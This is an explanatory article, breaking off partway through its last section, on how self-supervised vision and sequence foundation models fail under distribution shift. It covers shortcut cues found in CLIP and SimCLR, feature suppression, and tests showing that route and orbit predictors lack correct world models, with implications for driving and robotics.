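# How self-supervised foundation models fail in unfamiliar scenes, and what that means for safety-critical use

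## How these models are trained, and what counts as a new scene

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as a base for others. Chatbots are the best-known products built this way, but developers now also use foundation models in systems that recognise images, drive cars and control robot arms. These systems encounter streets, kitchens and objects that were not in their training data. They often perform better there than earlier models did, but they still fail, and a failure can injure someone when the system is steering a car or moving a robot arm.

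Tracing such a failure to its cause requires some knowledge of what data the model was trained on at each stage and what it learned to predict from them.

### Training without labels

Older image models learned from photographs that people had labelled by hand, and the cost of labelling limits how much data a developer can use. Self-supervised learning avoids this cost by taking the correct answers from the data themselves. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a sentence with a gap, "I like ___ sprouts", where the missing word is the target. It is less obvious what to hide in an image, and researchers have tried several training objectives, each a different rule for what the model has to predict. After training, they usually want to keep the encoder (or backbone), which turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, for later parts to use.

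One family of objectives is contrastive. In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, a training step starts with a batch of N photographs. The program makes two altered copies, or views, of each one by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. The encoder turns all 2N views into features, and a small extra network, which the developers later throw away, turns each set of features into a vector z. Training then adjusts both networks so that two views of the same photograph get similar vectors and views of different photographs get dissimilar ones. For a view i whose partner is j, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

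$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}\,\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The sum in the denominator runs over every view k in the batch, and the symbol 𝟙 equals 0 when k is i and 1 otherwise, which excludes the comparison of i with itself. The temperature τ is a positive number; the smaller it is, the more the loss depends on the wrong candidates most similar to i. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner out of 2N − 1 candidates. With 4,096 photographs in a batch, the default in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the loss is log 8,191, or about 9, if all views are equally similar. It falls towards zero as the true partner becomes more similar to i than the other candidates are.

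The colour distortion is important because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues suspect that a network can match them by their colour histograms alone. Distorting the colours blocks this shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right.

CLIP applies the contrastive idea to images and their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million image–text pairs from the internet for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together so that each image's vector lies close to its own caption's vector and far from those of the other captions in the batch. CLIP can sort images into categories for which it had no labelled examples. A user writes the category names as short texts, and CLIP picks the text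 whose vector is nearest to the image's.

Masked autoencoders (MAE) learn by filling in gaps instead. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut an image into small patches, hide about 75% of them at random, and train the network to restore the missing pixels. They hide so many because images are repetitive. If only a few patches were missing, the network could restore them almost correctly by extending the neighbouring lines and textures. BERT, a language model trained on the same principle, typically has only 15% of the words in its training text masked. After training, the developers discard the decoder, which restores the pixels, and keep the encoder.

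Restoring pixels also means restoring detail that hardly matters, such as the exact texture of gravel. I-JEPA, from *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), predicts the features of the hidden regions instead of their pixels. It typically hides four large blocks of the image and predicts, from what remains, the features that a second encoder computes for those blocks. The prediction would become trivial if both encoders gave the same output for every image. To prevent this collapse, the second encoder is not trained directly; its weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's. I-JEPA also does not use hand-picked image alterations, as SimCLR does. The paper criticises these for building in biases that can hurt performance on other tasks. For instance, features that ignore colour would be a poor basis for reading a traffic light.

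*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these ideas. It uses self-distillation, in which a "student" network and a "teacher" network receive different crops of the same image and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher is again a moving average of the student, so the network in effect learns from a steadier version of itself. Some patches are also hidden from the student, and a further loss term trains it to match the teacher's output for them. The training set held 142 million images, which the developers selected automatically from a much larger pool to make the set varied.

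Language models in the GPT family use the last and simplest objective, which is to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The items can be words, snippets of sound, the amino acids in a protein, or positions along a route.

Researchers disagree about whether caption training counts as self-supervised. Radford and colleagues point to four earlier papers that learned from images paired with text and called the method unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, respectively. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), who developed the newer encoder *DINOv3*, class CLIP as weakly supervised and keep "self-supervised" for training on images alone. CLIP does qualify under the wider definition, in which the data supply their own targets, because nobody wrote the captions in order to train it. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) suggests that the only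 irreducible difference between CLIP and image-only contrastive methods may be whether an image is matched with a caption or with an altered copy of itself. This difference matters because a caption records what its writer thought worth mentioning, which, as Oquab and colleagues note, only roughly approximates what the image contains.

### From pretraining to the road

The pretraining described so far is followed by adaptation and then deployment, when the system is put to use. Adaptation usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the sequence with a model that estimates poverty from satellite images. Its developers might pretrain it on unlabelled images from the whole world, fine-tune it on labelled examples from Nigeria, and then use it in Malawi, where labels are scarce. The fine-tuning data is narrower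 than the pretraining data and does not include the country where the model is used.

Models for cars and robots normally learn to act during the narrow stage. Early robotic systems borrowed models trained on web text and images. Such data contain no robot actions or physical interaction, as Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundation Models in Robotics*, so developers had to attach a conventional controller. Today many developers build vision-language-action models (VLAs), which *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) describes as mapping camera images and a language instruction directly to robot actions. A VLA usually starts from a pretrained vision-language model and learns to act by imitation. An expert drives the car or guides the arm, and the model learns to output the expert's actions. These recordings need no hand labelling either, so imitation closely resembles next-item prediction,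 with actions in place of words. But someone has to perform the task first, and recorded demonstrations are much scarcer than photographs.

Developers can also choose how much of the pretrained encoder to change. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) compares the main options for a robot policy: train the encoder from scratch, keep the pretrained one frozen, or fine-tune it along with the rest of the policy.

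Some models do not learn actions by imitation. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) pretrains a model on internet video by predicting hidden features, then trains it further on 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings to predict how the scene changes when the arm moves. The robot uses this model to plan its actions towards a given subgoal.

Because the stages are separate, the same accident can have different causes. Suppose a car drives into hay bales stacked across a road. The encoder may produce nearly the same features for hay bales as for open road, in which case pretraining is at fault. Or the features may differ, but none of the recorded drivers ever had to stop for such an obstacle, so the part of the model that chooses the action never learned to respond to it. The two crashes look identical to an observer, and telling them apart takes an experiment on the model's internals or its training data. Many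 published tests report only the crash.

### Four ways a scene can be new

A distribution shift is a gap between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. Input that resembles the training data is in-distribution, and input that differs from it in some stated respect is out-of-distribution. Both terms describe a relation to a dataset, so a scene that looks odd to a person may still be in-distribution. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, mention an earlier scheme that lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the automated systems then available from BMW and Daimler drove only in traffic jams. They propose counting a scene as a corner case when its probability under the training data is close to zero. Under this definition, fog stops being a corner case once the developers add foggy images to the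 training data.

Whether a scene is new to a foundation model depends on which training data is counted. An encoder pretrained on web images has probably been trained on pictures of camels, even if the driving recordings contain none. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), which tests driving models in a simulator, allows any pretraining and forbids only training on the benchmark's own scenes and objects, because tracing what a large pretrained model was trained on is impractical. In tests of this kind, "unseen" means absent from the driving data.

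Novelty comes in at least four kinds, and a street can show each of them.

A change in appearance sounds like the mildest kind of new scene. The whole image looks different but the things in it are familiar, as when the same junction, with the same sort of traffic, is seen in fog or at night. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) puts changes of weather, time of day and location in this category.

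A changed layout puts familiar things in an unfamiliar arrangement, such as a car parked at an angle across the lane instead of along the kerb. Whether this causes problems depends on the model. Schmidt and colleagues observe that a known object in an odd place is not a corner case for a model that recognises objects wherever they are.

A new kind of object might be a deer crossing the road when every training example showed pedestrians doing so. The car should brake for the deer just as it would for a pedestrian.

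Finally, a familiar scene can require a new action. For example, ordinary lorries might block both lanes of an ordinary road. In the training data there was always a way round, but here the right action is to stop and wait.

This last kind can overlap with the others, because it concerns the output and they concern the input. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, call a change visual if it alters the images at the start of the task, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would now act differently. One change can be all three. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) similarly separates "nuisance" changes, which leave the required action the same, from "counterfactual" ones, which call for a different action. The distinction matters because a robot that merely replays a memorised movement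 will pass a nuisance test, where the old movement still works.

### How testers measure the difference

A zero-shot test evaluates a model in a new setting without training it further for that setting. The setting may not be wholly new, though, and Radford and colleagues caution that a zero-shot model can still benefit from misleading patterns that its pretraining data and the test share.

The generalisation gap is the drop in a model's performance between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. A fair measurement keeps everything else the same, so Gerstenecker and colleagues build their routes in pairs that share a place, traffic and goal but differ in one thing, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. They report the gap as a relative change. A model that completes 80% of the familiar routes and 60% of the altered ones has lost 20 percentage points, a relative drop of 25%. A model that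 drives badly everywhere can also have a small gap, so a small gap doesn't prove that a model drives well.

Driving tests also differ in whether the model's decisions affect what happens next. In open-loop testing, testers show the model a recording that its decisions can't change, and compare its planned path with the human driver's. In closed-loop testing, the model's actions change the scene, so after a small drift towards the kerb it must decide from a new view and may drift further. Open-loop tests require few resources and can use real footage, such as that in the widely used nuScenes dataset, but Gerstenecker and colleagues judge that they give limited insight into planning quality. Closed-loop tests mostly take place in simulators such as CARLA, whose graphics and traffic only approximate a real street.

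Companies that put vehicles on the road also use a boundary called the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, places, weather and other conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. Schmidt and colleagues note that existing systems depend on such limits, with specific weather, road types and geofenced areas. Standards for automated systems use the idea formally. The domain is different from the training distribution. People write down the domain in ordinary terms ("these districts, no snow"), while the training distribution is whatever the recordings happen to contain. If a runaway horse appears on a mapped street on a clear afternoon, the vehicle is still within its domain, but the training data may well include nothing like it.

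### Why broad pretraining looked promising

It was reasonable to expect foundation models to handle new scenes. If the pretraining data cover the whole world, they include much of what is missing from the data for a particular task. A model also cannot learn the quirks of a dataset it has not trained on. Experiments supported this expectation. Bommasani and colleagues cite a comparison in which CLIP and a conventionally trained network both score 76% on ImageNet, the standard photo-recognition test, but CLIP is ahead by 6 points on a replication of ImageNet with new photographs and by 35 points on sketches of the same categories. Across seven such shifts, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted images by up to 75%. The optimism continues in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025), where Sathyam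 and Li, of the robotaxi company Zoox, rate generalisation as "low" for traditional deep learning and "high" for every type of foundation model they compare.

Bommasani and colleagues were more cautious from the start. They doubted that scale alone would stop a model from relying on misleading correlations, such as grass predicting a cow, when both the pretraining and adaptation data contain them. They also noted that CLIP did poorly on satellite images.

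Radford and colleagues also froze CLIP's encoder and fitted a simple classifier on top of it with ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly, and most of CLIP's advantage in robustness over ordinary ImageNet models disappeared. They could not say why, or whether fine-tuning the whole network would do the same. Later work that Bommasani and colleagues review suggests that fine-tuning the whole network can do more harm because it can distort the pretrained features. On several vision datasets, a frozen encoder did better out of distribution than a fully fine-tuned one. These results matter for cars and robots because a driving model that learns its actions by imitation cannot skip adaptation and run zero-shot, as a photo classifier can.

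## Image models that rely on captions, logos and people

Freezing an encoder protects its pretrained features from damage during fine-tuning, but it also preserves any faults they already had. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such faults in CLIP, SimCLR and two related encoders in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). A journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

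Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in early twentieth-century Germany. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to respond to the facial expressions of the people asking the questions, and could not answer without seeing their faces. An image model can also give correct answers by relying on a shortcut, and an ordinary test will not reveal this if the test images contain the cue it uses. When an encoder has this fault, every system built on it can inherit the fault.

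### Splitting a similarity into pairs of features

An encoder's output, unlike a classifier's answer, is neither right nor wrong, so Kauffmann and colleagues studied similarity instead. They took two images to which an encoder gives similar features and asked which parts of the images make them similar. If Φ(x) is the list of features for image x, the similarity of two images is the dot product

$$y = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

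Their method, BiLRP, extends an older one called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from one output number and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides the number among the units that produced it, in proportion to what each contributed, until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP does this for both images and multiplies the results:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(y) = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

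The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first list by every entry of the second, which gives one number for each pair of pixels. Suppose an encoder had a single feature, with value 3 for one X-ray and 4 for another, so that their similarity is 12. LRP attributes 2 of the 3 to a printed letter in the first X-ray and 3 of the 4 to a printed letter in the second, leaving 1 for the lungs in each. The similarity of 12 then splits into 6 from the two letters, 5 from pairs of a letter with lungs, and only 1 from the two pairs of lungs. In practice, Kauffmann and colleagues sum the values of the pixel pairs within each pair of patches and draw lines between the patches that contribute most.

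Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* that explanation methods sometimes highlight irrelevant regions, and that some produce plausible pictures even for a network with random weights. A BiLRP picture is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about what an encoder uses. To test it, one has to change the highlighted cue and see whether accuracy changes.

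### Text on chest X-rays

PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on its features to detect COVID-19. To imitate the early pandemic, when few scans of infected patients existed, they merged two collections. One held 2,597 scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all negative because they date from 1992 to 2015. The other held 535 scans, 342 positive and 193 negative, from a public GitHub collection compiled from many sources.

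The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative scans) was 88.6%. It classified every NIH test scan correctly. On the GitHub scans alone, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it labelled 10 of the 25 healthy scans (40%) as COVID-19. Because there were only 25 of these scans, the 95% confidence interval for that error rate is wide, from roughly 23% to 59%.

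BiLRP traced the similarity between positive scans to text that appeared on both. Visualizations of the classifier's decisions also highlighted annotations. The classifier treated markings in the upper right corner, where the NIH scans typically had them, as evidence against COVID-19. The healthy GitHub scans had different markings, so the classifier often misclassified them.

The merged dataset made this failure likely with any encoder. All the positive scans came from GitHub, and 2,552 of the 2,720 negative training scans came from the NIH. Someone who guessed the diagnosis from the collection alone would have been right for 94% of the training scans. *Navigating Shortcuts* calls such a correlation sampling-induced, because it arises from how people gathered the data and does not exist among patients. Kauffmann and colleagues do not report results for a supervised encoder on this test,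 so it is unclear whether one would have done better. However, PubMedCLIP made the text easy for the classifier to use. It inherited that tendency from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work.

### Trucks with logos and fish with people

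Kauffmann and colleagues next used everyday photographs to test three general-purpose encoders: CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which resembles SimCLR but prevents collapse differently. They compared these with a network of the same architecture trained on ImageNet's labels. They trained two linear classifiers on top of each encoder, one for ImageNet's eight kinds of truck and one for its 16 kinds of fish.

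Some of ImageNet's garbage truck photographs have a text logo in the lower left corner. According to BiLRP, the similarity between two such photographs came from the logo in CLIP, and from the truck itself in SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Kauffmann and colleagues then pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test photographs, so that it no longer indicated any one class.

In the fish images, the suspicious cue was people, because anglers are often photographed holding their catch. In photographs of coho salmon, BiLRP highlighted the person's face for CLIP, the person's body for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, and the fish for the supervised network. Kauffmann and colleagues used an object detector to find the test photographs that contained people, and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer favoured particular species. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

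| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

In the truck test, the logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points, or 18 photographs, and that of the other encoders by less than one point. Of CLIP's errors on these photographs, 55.1% were trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. CLIP still ranked second, down from first.

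The fish result is harder to interpret. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% overall to 78.6% on photographs with people, but it was just as low on photographs without them. Every encoder's overall score is higher than both of its partial scores, which is impossible for a plain average, so the reweighting must have lowered at least one partial score. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse with people than without. The errors are better evidence against SimCLR. When a photograph contained a person, more than 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' errors assigned the fish to one of the six species that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

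The supervised network also had an advantage. Its original training included labels for these same trucks and fish, so it had very likely learned to focus on them.

### Why cropping favours people and captions favour text

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the differences between encoders to their training tasks. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match two random crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops, so features of that person are enough to match them. A logo in the corner will often fall outside at least one crop, which makes it a poor cue. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and printed text or a recognisable face often helps to identify the right caption. These explanations fit the results, but the researchers did not retrain an encoder with different crops or captions to test them.

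This explains why an encoder would learn about people, but not why it would fail to learn about the fish as well. Earlier research on contrastive learning supplies a reason, known as feature suppression: an encoder that can already match its training pairs with one feature may discard another. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that the standard contrastive loss allows this. They let the number of wrong candidates grow without limit, where the loss, apart from a constant, becomes

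$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

Here f(x) is the encoder's output, a vector of length 1; x⁺ is another view of the same photograph; and x⁻ is a different photograph. The first term is smallest when both views of a photograph get the same vector, and the second when the vectors for different photographs are spread evenly over the unit sphere.

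If photographs varied only in the person and the fish, each evenly and independently of the other, an encoder could minimise both terms of the loss by recording only the person or only the fish. Robinson and colleagues proved more generally that, for any one feature, an encoder that discards it entirely and another that keeps it can both reach the lowest possible loss. More training of the same kind therefore won't necessarily make an encoder that ignores the fish start recording it. Real photographs do not meet the proof's assumptions, and the proof does not establish how often encoders suppress features in practice.

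Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to perform better on colour and worse on shape and texture. Lowering the temperature τ, which puts more weight on the most similar wrong candidates, improved performance on shape and texture but reduced it on colour.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, placed two handwritten digits on a blank canvas, kept the first small and enlarged the second in steps. When both digits were the same size, a classifier on SimCLR's features recognised the first 98.7% of the time. When the second was four times as wide, accuracy on the first fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. A supervised network stayed at about 99% throughout. With a lower temperature, SimCLR's accuracy fell less, to 39.9%. This is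 worrying for street scenes, where a lorry can fill most of the picture and a child only a small part, though digits on a blank canvas are very different from a street.

Chen, Luo and Li attached a random number to each image and kept it the same in both views. A few bits were enough to stop contrastive encoders from learning useful features, but had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) links this problem, known as feature suppression, to caption training too, citing evidence that CLIP gives unreasonably similar features to images with different content.

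### Whether the method or the data is to blame

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these faults come more from the learning method than from the data. The digit experiment supports their conclusion, because SimCLR and the supervised network trained on the same kind of images and only SimCLR lost the small digit. Their own comparisons are weaker evidence, because CLIP and SimCLR differ in their training data as well as their objectives, and the garbage-truck logos are a quirk of ImageNet. Kauffmann and colleagues note that earlier research had found supervised networks relying on those logos too.

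Kang and colleagues held the architecture fixed and compared three training methods: ordinary supervision, masked autoencoding (MAE) and DINO, the self-distillation method that preceded DINOv2. Their networks divide an image into 196 patches. The team removed one patch at a time and recorded how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell. Their score is the largest fall caused by removing a patch outside the object's bounding box, divided by the largest fall caused by removing one inside it. A score above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

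On the 26,317 photographs that all three networks classified correctly, the average score was 0.35 for DINO, 0.64 for the supervised network and 0.68 for MAE. The training method matters, but a method without labels can be better or worse than supervision. On photographs that at least one network got wrong, the averages were much closer, at 0.83 for DINO, 0.94 for the supervised network and 0.84 for MAE. Scores also varied widely between photographs, and a patch outside the box is not always a misleading cue, since some boxes leave out part of the object.

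The data affected all three networks. Ping-pong balls, ice-hockey pucks and space bars had the three highest average scores for every network. Many of the objects in high-scoring photographs are tiny, and in sports photographs the networks often relied on the player. Watermarks were another common cue.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Invisible Shortcuts*, changing the training data but keeping the method the same. They studied traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. These traces are hardly visible to people but correlate with content. Photographs of football, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images, in which the link between camera settings and caption topics was weak, natural or strong, and trained encoders on each with CLIP's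 objective. The stronger the link, the more the camera settings interfered with recognising what was in the picture.

The same happened with supervised training when the researchers gave each ImageNet class its own typical compression setting. A larger dataset did not help. Compression and content are naturally more closely linked in ImageNet-21k, the bigger version of ImageNet, than in the standard version, and networks trained on it were more sensitive to these traces.

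The data determine which cues predict the target, and the method affects which of those cues the encoder keeps, so the claim that the method matters more than the data is too strong. Neither alone explains the truck result, because CLIP's features made text easy to use and the text in ImageNet's photographs helped the classifier predict the label.

Training methods also differ in more than whether they use labels. Stojnić and colleagues found that a supervised network became much less sensitive to camera and compression traces when they altered its training images by changing their colours, blurring them and converting them to greyscale. DINOv2 uses the same alterations, which may explain part of its advantage.

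### Removing the cue

Kauffmann and colleagues tried to remove CLIP's sensitivity to text without retraining the model. In an early layer, they deleted the feature maps that responded most to text. A feature map is a grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in an image. Deleting five maps raised accuracy on the trucks with added logos from 80.5% to 85.0% and left accuracy on the original photographs at about 85%. Deleting 20 maps reduced both figures to 81.2%.

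This repair takes little work, but someone has to know which cue to remove. Kauffmann and colleagues report it only for the trucks, not for the X-rays, where a mistake would matter more. The repair also works only if the task doesn't depend on text, so it would not suit a car that has to read road signs.

They had similar success with systems that look for manufacturing defects. One of these compares the pixels of a new product photograph with those of flawless examples. It missed 4% of defects at first, but 26% after the researchers switched to a resizing method that produces smoother images, because it had relied partly on fine-grained noise that the new method removed. Blurring all images, in training and in use, restored its performance.

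Other fixes act on the encoder's features more broadly. Robinson and colleagues changed the contrastive loss so that it treats the correct match as slightly less similar than it is, and the wrong ones as slightly more similar. This makes the easiest feature less sufficient for telling them apart. On their artificial images, the encoder captured colour, shape and texture better at the same time. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy rose only slightly, from 80.4% to 81.1%.

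Stojnić and colleagues added one linear layer to an unchanged encoder and trained the layer to hide an image's compression settings. The layer also reduced sensitivity to other traces that it had not been trained to hide, such as the camera model. Accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted photographs often improved, most of all for the encoders that had been most sensitive, such as CLIP. The layer sometimes reduced accuracy for DINOv2.

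That fits their broader finding that the DINO family depends less on these traces than encoders trained with labels or captions. DINO models can still depend on them, because a trace that appears in two views of the same image helps to match those views. Stojnić and colleagues tested DINO and DINOv2, while Kang and colleagues tested only the original DINO. Their results give reason to hope that DINOv3 also depends less on these traces, but neither group tested it.

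## Sequence models that predict routes and orbits without learning the map or the law

An encoder that matches fishing photographs by the angler's face relies on a cue that usually works, but it ignores the fish. Similarly, a sequence model may predict the next turn of a route, position of a planet or frame of a video very accurately without having learned the street map or law of motion behind the sequence. Researchers call an internal representation of that map or law a world model. A world model matters most when the task changes, because the map or law still holds in a new situation, but the usual order of events may not.

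Researchers have tested for world models in settings simple enough that they knew the correct map or law exactly.

### Taxi directions in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next direction in routes through Manhattan. They represented the streets as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, and computed routes through it using the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The models never received a map. One learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from shortest routes on a graph with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks.

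All three models did well on ordinary tests. They produced valid routes for new pairs of origin and destination 96% to 99% of the time, and the shortest-route model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

To reconstruct the map these routes implied, the researchers sampled routes between 6,400 random pairs of points. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and no streets, then follows each route turn by turn. If a turn matches a real street, the algorithm draws that street. If the model turns where no street exists, the algorithm adds one, choosing the end point that makes the largest number of later turns possible. It also limits the length of each street and the number of streets that can leave an intersection.

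This procedure is lenient, but the random-walk model's map still contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. To test whether a few errors could ruin a map drawn from a good model, the researchers also randomly corrupted correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

They then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a legal route to the destination. The table gives the percentage of routes that stayed valid.

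| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Changing one turn in a hundred made the shortest-route model fail on almost a third of its routes. A likely reason is that its training data contained no examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn, whereas random walks contain many odd turns. Driving models that imitate experts may have the same problem, because experts rarely get into trouble and so rarely demonstrate how to recover.

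### Two maps that fit the same routes

A small example shows why accurate predictions don't show that a model has learned the right map. Suppose a town has four junctions at the corners of a square, with A in the north-west, B in the north-east, C in the south-west and D in the south-east. Two-way streets one kilometre long join A to B, B to D and A to C. On the true map, a winding two-kilometre street also joins C to D, but a false map omits it. Taxis take the shortest route, and every journey in the training data starts at A or B.

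| Journey | True map | False map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A to C | south | south |
| A to D | east, south | east, south |
| B to C | west, south | west, south |
| A to D, forced south at A | south, **east** | south, **north**, east, south |

Both maps predict every training turn perfectly, so both have zero loss and training gives no reason to prefer either. They differ only in the shortest route between C and D, which no taxi in the training data needs but a taxi may need after a detour. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification.

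A little evidence about C would hardly help. Suppose one training route in 1,000 ran from C to D and the rest from A to D. A model that gave "east" and "north" equal probability at C would have a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on that turn. This would add only about 0.0003 to the average loss over all 1,999 turns.

Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme case in which Connect 4 is played on a board with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

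They therefore propose a test that looks further ahead. It takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the model also accepts, after one route, the continuations it generates after the other. A model with a correct map would always pass. The random-walk model passed in 50% of the sampled cases and the shortest-route model in 10%, although nearly all of their next turns were legal.

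### Planets without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be by describing its orbit as an ellipse. Newton's law of gravitation explained why the orbits are ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's description could not solve. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned the law of gravitation or only how to predict orbits.

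They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, including in systems it had not trained on. To find out what it had learned, they used a method they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when a few examples fit many rules. The probe has five steps:

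1. Choose the world model to test for. Under Newtonian mechanics, the state of an orbit consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses.
2. Make up many small tasks whose answers depend only on that state. For the orbits there were 100 tasks with 100 examples each, and each answer was a simple linear function of the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task.
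4. Give all the copies the same new orbits and record their answers.
5. Check whether the copies treat two orbits alike when their states are alike, and differently when their states differ.

For the last step, the measure of how alike the copies treat orbits x and x′ is

$$I(x,x') = -\frac{1}{100}\sum_{D}\bigl(m_D(x)-m_D(x')\bigr)^2$$

where m_D(x) is the answer for x from the copy fine-tuned on task D. A value near zero means that the two orbits got similar answers on every task. The researchers calculated the same measure for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. If the orbit model had learned Newtonian mechanics, its values should have matched the oracle's. They didn't. It often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with nearly the same state.

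A more concrete test used the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

with m₁ and m₂ for the masses, r for the distance and G for a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of this force. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for five samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different formula. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the test was feasible.

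These formulas are best fits to poor predictions, and the network may not compute anything like them. But they do show that no single law of gravity describes its predictions.

When Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to the board game Othello, the results suggested that models may learn which next moves are legal instead of the full board. Models were worse at telling two boards apart if the boards allowed the same next moves. A transformer scored 0.46 on such pairs and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves, where 1 is perfect. Training to predict the next move rewards a model for knowing which moves are legal, and that often doesn't require knowing the exact position of every disc.

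### Balls that speed up to match the training videos

Developers hope to use video generators as simulators for robots and cars, which requires generated objects to move correctly. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on simulated two-dimensional scenes of a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest.

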